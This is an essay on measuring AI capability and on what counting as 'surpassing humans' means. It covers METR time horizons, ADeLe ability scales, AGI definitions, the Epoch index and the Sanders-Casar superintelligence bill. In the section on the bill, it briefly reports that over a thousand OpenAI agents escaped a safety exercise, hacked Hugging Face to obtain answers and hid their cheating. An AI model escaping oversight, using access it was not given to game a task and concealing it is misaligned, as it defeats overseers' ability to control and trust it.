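The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them among a thousand workers.

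The formula implies that each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by the same factor. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four. Its odds were therefore even at 16 hours and four to one at four hours, so each doubling halved them. If the same curve held for much shorter tasks, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. That is a rough estimate, since METR (2026) warns that a curve with two parameters can't fit very high and very low success rates separately. But it shows roughly how much the horizon depends on the choice of 50%, which Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a low bar.

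Horizons have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. In November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

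### Where the time scale gives out

The figures for the longest tasks are the least certain. To find a model's limit, testers need tasks that the model fails, and by spring 2026 the best models were solving some of METR's hardest. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks.

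Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. In January METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The November update has harder tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates too. So a horizon of "a working week" is based largely on judgement about how long people would take.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, worked out how much errors in the human times matter. Suppose the people METR timed were all faster or slower than the typical professional, by as much as such people tend to differ from one another. Every horizon would then be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Counting the attempts that people failed would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every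 version of the analysis. METR's graph is therefore much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how it compares with people. The doubling time may be less reliable if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

Human time is an imperfect guide to what AI finds hard. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated each task's difficulty for AI separately from its human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Michell's question about whether mental tests measure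 a quantity applies here too, because measuring tasks in minutes doesn't show that the ability to do longer ones is a quantity.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human sample is very small and biased. METR says the people it timed have about five years' experience on average and mostly went to leading universities, but came to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee. Someone who already knows the project would be much faster, perhaps up to ten times faster according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

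Time horizons measured on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% horizon at roughly two or three hours. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's data were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If familiarity with the project accounts for a full factor of ten, a gap of three or four times remains.

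Some of that gap must come from differences in the tasks. METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is messier. The comparison is imperfect, though, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to delegate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language news report, includes the company's warning that employees may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, success rates will understate the progress.

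### Rating what each task demands

Working time measures every task on one scale, whereas ADeLe, a system described in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, 2025), rates each question on 18. These include logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, attention, metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and volume (roughly how much material the task involves). A language model uses written guidelines to give each question a level from 0 to 5 or more on each scale. A subject's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

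The ratings describe the question regardless of who answers it, so researchers can use them to predict how a model will do on questions it has never seen. Researchers can also use them to check what a benchmark tests. For example, Zhou's group found that a logic test taken from civil service exams also required specialised knowledge.

But level 4 on one scale need not be as impressive as level 4 on another. Romero and colleagues tried to fix this by tying every scale to the share of the world's population that would succeed:

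level = −log_*B*(share of people who succeed)

The original guidelines assumed that *B* was about 10 on every scale, so each extra level would make success about ten times rarer. To find the actual value for a scale, Romero and colleagues took the questions on which no other demand was higher than the one the scale measures, estimated how many people in the world could answer them, and measured how fast that number fell from one level to the next.

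| Scale | Estimated *B* | People who would succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |
| Comprehension | about 1 | about as many as at level 0 |

A chart of a model's raw levels would be very misleading if these figures are right. A model at level 3 in both volume and knowledge would look balanced, but its performance on volume would be about 250 times rarer among people than its performance on knowledge. The figure for comprehension also gives reason to doubt the ratings themselves, because questions rated harder to understand under the guidelines were no harder for people to answer. After adjusting the scales, Romero and colleagues conclude that, relative to humans, current AI does better in knowledge than in the other dimensions.

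The human data are the weak point. Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how everyone would do from the results of the people who had taken each test. They checked this method by having the models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by only three or four percentage points. On TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at only 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated with the true ones at about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the estimates less accurate on that test.

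Even a perfect calibration against the world's population would show only how a model compares with people in general. Most people have never studied organic chemistry, so a model could outdo 99.9% of humanity at it and still be worse than an ordinary chemist. Someone deciding whether to replace a chemist with a model would need to compare it with chemists.

### Scoring AI on human abilities

AGI commonly means an AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten broad abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of differences in human test scores, and each ability counts for 10% of the total.

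| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

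The totals depend heavily on the equal weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20% and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. If those three counted for only 5% each, it would score 48.5%. Its geometric mean would be zero, because it scored zero on storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that a system could score 90% while having the equivalent of amnesia, and recommend reporting the ability profile along with the total.

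Research on human test scores does not support equal weights. The factor *g* gives abilities unequal weights, according to how strongly each correlates with the others in people, and those correlations may not hold for machines. GPT-5's scores of 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories would be extraordinary in a person, because someone who had formed no new memories since birth would never have learned mathematics.

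The score also stops at 100%. GPT-5 knows far more facts than any well-educated adult, but this can't earn it more than 10 points for knowledge or make up for a weakness elsewhere. The method can therefore show that AI has caught up with people on an ability, but not how far it has gone past them. Most educated adults probably wouldn't get full marks, since the tasks range from calculus to history and several sciences.

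GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models would surely improve on some of its low scores. The best models have since solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-2, which also tests reasoning about new problems. Long-term memory is harder to judge because developers let models keep notes between sessions or read enormous amounts of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such methods as ways of working around a missing ability, while someone who cares only about results might give models full credit for using them. People use notebooks too, but they can remember a good deal without them.

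### A general factor among models

Researchers can also look for structure in the models' own scores, rather than borrowing the structure of human abilities. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a general factor summarised the scores well, much as *g* does for people. Larger models scored higher on this factor, although each increase in size helped less than the one before. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much the models had been taught.

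Whether one factor is enough to describe differences between AI models depends on the models and tests. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) described the results of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one did. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one component explained about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores and three explained about 97%. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI reported that benchmark scores mostly reflected a general capability. It also found a second dimension, which separated models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite pattern. Epoch called this dimension "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first type.

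The first component is larger than in humans, where *g* typically explains about 40% of the variance, but that doesn't mean AI has a more unified intelligence. Newer models are trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, which tend to raise every score at once. Suppose that among models from the same year, scores on two tests are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 5 points, but that the average score on both tests rises by 10 points a year. In a sample covering five years, the tests will correlate at 0.89. Psychologists would get a similar result if they tested children of all ages together, because 15-year-olds do better than five-year-olds at nearly everything. They normally avoid this by comparing people of the same age.

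Models are also not independent of one another. Many are variants of a few originals, and even rival companies use similar designs and train on much of the same text. Five hundred models may therefore provide much less evidence than five hundred people, just as two closely related primate species provide less than two distantly related ones. A model trained on many biology textbooks was probably trained on many law textbooks too, so knowledge of the two subjects will be correlated across models whether or not it comes from a single capacity.

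A general factor among models could still reflect something real. More training might improve a few processes that every task needs, or it might help many separate skills equally. Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, just as human test scores couldn't distinguish Spearman's theory from Thomson's. But AI researchers can do experiments that psychologists can't. For example, they can train copies of a model that differ only in how much mathematics they have seen, then check whether their performance in law or programming also differs.

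### One number for each model

Epoch uses the general pattern to compute an index of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and finds the values that best fit the equation

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the Rasch model with an added slope. It lets Epoch compare AI models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. For example, if an old model took tests 1 and 2 and a new one took tests 3 and 4, the results of a third model that took all four show how much harder tests 3 and 4 are.

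Epoch set the index's arbitrary unit by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The Russian report says the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's estimate, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, so 14 points would mean nearly three doublings a year. The two scales agree fairly well because both rely on tasks with checkable answers, and Naam argues that neither predicts success in real work.

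Nguyen and Fithian note that the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to any outside measure such as human time, but that this also makes it harder to interpret. The index also has no obvious place for people. A biologist might get 80% of the questions right on a biology benchmark and almost none on an advanced mathematics benchmark, and no single value of *C* would predict both results. The index works for models because good models tend to do well on most of the tests, which isn't true of human specialists.

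Models with the same overall score can also be quite different to use. In late November, the commentator Zvi reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 62 on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that Anthropic's was ahead only at its most expensive setting. Yet he said OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and often fails to understand what the user wants.

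### How uneven the profiles remain

AI's profile is still very uneven by human standards. In OpenAI's figures for October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. These differences partly reflect how hard the tasks in each category were, but few engineers would find monitoring a training run so much easier than launching one.

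AI models also have weaknesses in judgement. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its staff could use, then had the staff assess the designs. Faisal reports that none was good enough to use, and the models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. In a survey, OpenAI's researchers said they were still better than AI at choosing promising ideas and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. People came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one researcher said that an AI agent had suggested important ones.

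AI models also get some simple questions wrong. In February 2026 a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. When the company Opper put it to 53 models, 42 answered "walk", even though the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. R&D World also reports that the best AI system scored 38.8% on a test of working with scientific papers, while people with PhDs scored 83.5%. These results are from early 2026 or before, and newer models may do much better.

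Many of AI's weaknesses are shrinking. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents went from being 57% as likely to succeed at the longer tasks as at the shorter ones to 76% as likely, so length had become less of an obstacle. Judgement may also be improving. A year ago METR's staff rated every model clearly below the bar for designing tests, but Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar".

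It is much harder to say how fast judgement will improve. METR has only a few tasks that test it, and people must mark them by hand. Developers have the same difficulty in training, since they can run a program a million times to see whether it works but can't quickly find out whether a research idea was good. This is some reason to expect judgement to lag behind, though perhaps not for long. One OpenAI researcher still claimed to be better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

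## What would count as AI surpassing humans

Better judgement would remove one of AI's clearest weaknesses, but people could still disagree about whether AI had surpassed humans, because they use at least five different standards. The easiest is to pass for a person in conversation, and the hardest is to exceed the whole human species. The standards differ in which humans AI has to beat, at which tasks and by how much, and most leave at least one of these unspecified.

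### Passing for a person

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing decided that the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that within about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The game, now known as the Turing test, compares the machine with whichever person is taking part.

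The Turing test evidently measures acting as well as intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues report in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. But Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who ran the experiment, had told the model to act like a shy young person who used internet slang. Without those instructions, judges took it for the human only 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, 23% of the time, and the far more capable GPT-4o 21% of the time.

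The Turing test can't show that a machine is better than people. In one of the conversations Turing imagined, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The machine waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. An instant correct answer would reveal that it was a machine, so a machine has to hide some of its strengths to pass.

### Matching people at most tasks

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually require human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, but the required range varies. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) requires AI to match or surpass humans at "virtually all cognitive tasks". A 2025 US Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, requires only the potential to do so at "most cognitive tasks".

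Being above the human median at all abilities is a much stricter standard than being above it at most. Suppose there are 20 unrelated abilities and a person has an even chance of being above the median at each. That person has a 41% chance of being above the median at 11 or more, but less than a one in a million chance of being above it at all 20. Human abilities are correlated, which makes the stricter standard easier to meet, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5, only about one person in 21 would meet it.

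In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to specify more exactly which humans AI should be compared with. Their lowest level, Emerging, means doing as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso mean reaching at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and Superhuman means outperforming everyone. "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The tasks include learning new skills, but physical tasks aren't required. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of 2023 as Emerging.

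These levels make clear which people AI has to match, but they don't include a fixed list of tasks. A system counts as Competent overall if it reaches that level at most tasks. A model could be at the Virtuoso level in mathematics and the Emerging level in planning a research project, and its overall level would depend on how many separate tasks someone divided each of those areas into.

### Doing most paid work

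OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, wages or prices determine how much each task counts. The comparison group is presumably the people who do the work now, though the charter mentions only "humans".

Much still depends on whether physical work counts. Suppose that 60% of all wages pay for computer work and 40% for manual work, and that AI outperforms people at 80% of the computer work and none of the manual work. It then outperforms them at 48% of all work by value, which narrowly fails a definition that requires more than half. If the definition covers only computer work, the same AI passes with 80%.

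The definition also doesn't include cost. An AI that does an accountant's job slightly better, but at ten times the price, outperforms the accountant without replacing anyone. If it did the job slightly worse for a hundredth of the price, it might replace many accountants.

The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had once agreed to define AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. This definition is precise, but a company could earn that much from a very popular product that nobody would call generally intelligent.

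### Exceeding the best, or everyone at once

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics, the best novelist at writing novels and the best diplomat at diplomacy, which no human has ever come close to doing.

Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is slightly less demanding. In 2014 he described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" allows a few exceptions, and domains that interest nobody don't count. The definition doesn't specify which humans, but in 1998 Bostrom wrote of "the best human brains", which makes the standard close to Good's. Other definitions allow no exceptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the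 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, uses "superintelligence" for AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

Some people compare AI with humanity as a whole. *SHOULD WE BAN ARTIFICIAL SUPERINTELLIGENCE?*, an anonymous online essay, imagines systems that surpass "the cognitive abilities of our entire species combined". This could mean beating the best human at each task, which is Good's standard, or beating everyone working together. The second standard is much higher, because groups can outdo their best members. But eight billion people have never worked together on one task, so nobody knows what level an AI would have to reach to meet it.

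### A definition for a criminal law

A vague standard does more harm in a criminal law than in a philosophical argument. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would punish offenders with up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law.

Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published when they announced the bill, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". By 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the definition was AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Suppose an AI is better than people in 30 of 100 domains,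 equal to them in 30 and worse in 40. It would be a superintelligence under the first definition, because it matches or exceeds people in 60 domains, which is surely a broad range, but not under the second, because it exceeds them in only 30.

Even the second wording sets a much lower bar than Good or Bostrom did, because it doesn't require AI to be *greatly* better than people or to beat the best of them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that superintelligence generally means something beyond AGI, but this wording hardly goes beyond it. Under the 2025 Senate bill, AGI had to match or exceed humans at most cognitive tasks. Apart from the difference between tasks and domains, the second wording adds only that matching humans isn't enough.

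A system can also qualify under the second half of the definition, which *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes as the ability to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion measures power, which depends on much besides intelligence. A system might meet it with a few dangerous abilities, without being good at anything else.

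The bill also bans any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, described as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call lists others, including the capacity to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Reason, which opposes the bill, argues that it would ban existing AI, since the bill's sponsors said in their press release that models "can automate research to build smarter AI". This is hard to dispute given the bill's wording. AI systems have also already attempted deception. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers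 to their assignment, and tried to hide that they were cheating.

Donald Trump uses the word even more loosely, in a way that would cover any AI system, including a spam filter. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, he told the United Nations that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

### The argument that AI is already there

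Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. (This Chen is not the one who proposed defining intelligence as accurate prediction.)

Chen and colleagues begin with a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and ask what "a human" means here. If it means the top expert at each task, nobody qualifies. Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry but was not an expert in number theory. If it means someone competent at every task, the standard is still too high, since Einstein couldn't speak Mandarin. They conclude that a definition that excludes almost every human must describe something other than general intelligence.

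Their own argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Humans have general intelligence. Yann LeCun and a few others deny this, but Chen and colleagues set that view aside as too far from most discussion of AI.
2. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and ordinary humans show how much is enough. It comes in degrees, so a child, an average adult and Einstein all have it.
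3. It doesn't require perfection, the ability to do every task, a human way of thinking, or superintelligence.
4. No single test proves that a person has it. People infer it from what others say and do, because it is the best explanation of their behaviour.
5. Current AI models show at least as much breadth and depth as people accept as enough in one another.
6. General intelligence is therefore the best explanation of what the models do.

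Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises three levels of evidence for the fifth step. The first, Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues argued in February that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that nobody should demand the third because so few humans reach it.

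Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* made a similar claim in 2023, before these models existed. It compared the chatbots of the time with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was extremely slow by later standards, but people recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run many kinds of program. The comparison is useful for judging AI's breadth, but less helpful for judging whether AI has reached a human *level*, since ENIAC's generality didn't depend on how well it did anything.

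The case for general intelligence as the best explanation of what AI can do depends on how weak the rival explanations are. The obvious rival in February was that models repeat or recombine what they have read. That explanation is much less plausible now, because AI has since solved famous mathematical problems whose solutions nobody had written down, and has learned unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. A better explanation is that developers have trained models in a very large number of separate skills, without any general capacity behind them. This would explain why models do best where answers are easy to check, since developers can train them most there. But people are also better at what they have practised, so the pattern doesn't exclude general intelligence.

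### Replies to the argument

The inference in the fourth step seems safer for people than for machines. A person who solves an olympiad problem can usually also follow a recipe and notice when a friend is upset. Developers often have human tests in mind when they train a model, so the same solution is much weaker evidence of the model's other abilities, as Chollet argued about chess.

Chen and colleagues can answer that they don't rely on one test or one field, and that the evidence covers practical and creative work as well as exams. They also ask for comparisons that aren't biased towards humans. The range of evidence answers much of the objection, because there is no need to assume that abilities come together if someone has tested each one directly. But this works only for abilities that someone has tested, and nobody thought to test whether a model would tell people to walk to a car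 wash until a question about it spread online.

Another reply is that real intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without anyone thinking him less intelligent. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without a body, because he was 21 when he was diagnosed and had already learned about the world in the usual way. But if the question is what a system can do now, how it developed matters only as a reason to expect gaps in its abilities, which testers can look for.

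The uneven abilities of AI models are harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues reply that individual humans are uneven too, and that a profile unlike a human's can still be general. This is enough to defend the word "general", but it supports "human-level" less well. Einstein's lack of Mandarin was an ordinary gap that a few years of lessons would have filled. It would be much more surprising if a mathematician of his ability got the car-wash question wrong. There may be no single human level that describes a profile that strange.

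*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, makes a different criticism: Chen and colleagues slip from general intelligence to AGI, and the question they ask is a bigger problem than their answer. The slip matters because the two standards differ. A ten-year-old has general intelligence by anybody's definition but can't do most of the cognitive tasks that adults do for a living, so an AI with a ten-year-old's abilities would not be AGI on OpenAI's definition or on Morris's Competent level. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes Chen and colleagues' conclusion as "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". That claim is defensible, but it is weaker than the claim that AI can do what most adults can do, or that it has surpassed them.

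### The standards in December 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and agents now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person a working week. But people are still better at choosing which research ideas to pursue, agents still fail at many research tasks that take a person a few hours, and robots controlled by the best models can't reliably do the laundry. The table applies each standard to this evidence.

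| Standard | Whom AI has to match or beat | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for a person in a five-minute typed conversation | An ordinary person | Yes, since 2025 |
| Has enough breadth and depth to count as generally intelligent (Chen and colleagues) | Ordinary people, including children | Probably |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Adults in general | Probably, for tasks on a computer |
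| Reaches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks (Morris's Competent level) | Adults who have the skill | Undecidable without a list of tasks |
| Exceeds human performance across most domains (the Act) | Unspecified | Undecidable as worded |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | The people who do it now | No |
| Far surpasses humans in all or virtually all domains (Good and Bostrom) | The best person in each domain | No |
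| Exceeds humanity combined | Everyone, working together | Undecidable as worded |

The third row is closest to what people usually mean by "smarter than humans", and its "probably" is a judgement. The typical adult knows little law, chemistry, programming or Portuguese, and the best models know a great deal of each. The typical adult would do better than the models only on a list consisting mainly of visual tasks, long-term memory and common sense about everyday life. Such a list would leave out most of what schools and universities teach.

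The list of tasks matters much more when AI is compared with skilled adults. The best models would beat the median professional in many fields on well-specified problems with checkable answers, but they would do much worse on tasks such as running a project for months or judging a colleague's half-finished idea. Neither group of tasks is obviously larger. More testing would help compare models and professionals on each task, but it can't determine how many tasks belong in each group.

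To apply the Act, a court would first have to decide whom "human" refers to. Prosecutors could argue that the leading companies had already built a superintelligence if the word means the typical adult, but they would have no case if it means the best specialist in each domain. This question matters less in practice because any one of the precursor traits listed in the bill is enough for a ban.

AI clearly fails two kinds of standard, for different reasons. It fails OpenAI's partly because so much paid work is physical, but mainly because the work has to be "highly autonomous", and agents still go wrong on many long tasks, even in the research their developers know best. It would fail Good's and Bostrom's standards even if agents never went wrong in this way, because it still falls short at choosing what is worth working on. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, but that choice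 is too important in too many fields to be one of them.

When an AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, it does something the world's mathematicians together had not managed, often after decades of trying with the whole published literature to help them. So on a few tasks AI has met something like the hardest standard in the table before meeting the standard for ordinary paid work. The comparison slightly overstates AI's achievement, because few mathematicians had worked full time on any one of these problems, and because AI learned its mathematics from them. AI has also now produced some of the evidence of superhuman ability that Chen and colleagues thought unnecessary, though mostly in one family of fields.

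### Whether critics keep moving the standard

People who work on AI often complain that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. Deep Blue won without it in 1997, and chess soon stopped counting as a test of intelligence. The same has happened to the Turing test. *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, notes that people have added expectations to the definition of AGI over the years, such as perfection. Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) suggests that if someone had taken the AI of early 2026 back to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, everyone who saw it, including the researchers, would have called it intelligent.

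That may be true, but first impressions are a poor standard. The official investigators of Clever Hans were impressed too.

Dropping a test is legitimate when someone shows that a system can pass it without the ability it was meant to reveal. Deep Blue showed this for chess. ELIZA's score shows it for the five-minute Turing test, since nobody thinks ELIZA was more intelligent than GPT-4o. Hofstadter's guess about how chess programs would have to work was reasonable but false, so it would have been a mistake to keep using chess as the test after 1997.

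Revising a test of intelligence is evasion when the only thing wrong with the old test is that a machine passed it. Suppose a critic says in 2024 that AI will have real mathematical insight when it solves a famous open problem, and says in 2026 that solving open problems is only calculation. The critic is just avoiding a concession unless they can explain how the machine solved the problem without insight, and would say the same of a human who found the same proof. Chen and colleagues have this kind of critic in mind when they write of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". The new test should also apply to people, and no human could pass one that required perfection or never making a silly mistake.

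Critics can seem to move the standard for AI surpassing humans even when none of them has changed their mind. Suppose ten critics each choose a different standard and keep it. One asks for chess, another for Go, a third for an olympiad medal, and the most demanding for a robot that can bring up a child. Each time AI meets a standard, the critic who set it is satisfied, and journalists turn to one who isn't. Showing that a particular person has evaded the question takes two statements from that person, the later one setting a different standard from the earlier one.

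People with other interests also move the standards. A company that wants investment has a reason to announce AGI early, while one whose contracts change when it reaches AGI may have a reason to announce it late. The wording of the Act changed from matching humans to exceeding them, which is the direction critics usually move the standard, although the Act's drafters want to ban such AI rather than deny that it exists.

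### Surpassing humans unevenly

The strictest standards are a poor guide to when AI will start to matter, as we can see from Good's own argument. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

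But the argument uses only one of the abilities in Good's definition. A machine that was brilliant at AI research but hopeless at novels, diplomacy and comforting people could set off the same process. The first of the Act's precursor traits covers this ability, and some evidence suggests that AI already has part of it. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development.

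Uneven abilities can also slow such a process. Suppose that writing and running code takes 60% of a research team's time and deciding what to try takes 40%. If AI did all of the coding instantly and none of the deciding, research would go only 2.5 times as fast, however good the code was. If AI did 95% of the work instantly, research would go 20 times as fast. The last few weaknesses are therefore worth studying because they greatly affect how quickly AI changes things, though they matter much less for whether it changes things at all.

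Running many copies of an AI can also make up for its lack of brilliance. Imagine an AI that is exactly as good as a competent programmer. It fails Good's standard, since thousands of people write better code. But a million copies running all 168 hours of the week would do as much work as 4.2 million programmers with 40-hour weeks. This wouldn't help with problems that only the best programmers can solve, because a million competent people may all miss the same idea. Most programming doesn't require the best programmers, though, so this AI could make it harder for competent programmers to find jobs even if it isn't a superintelligence.

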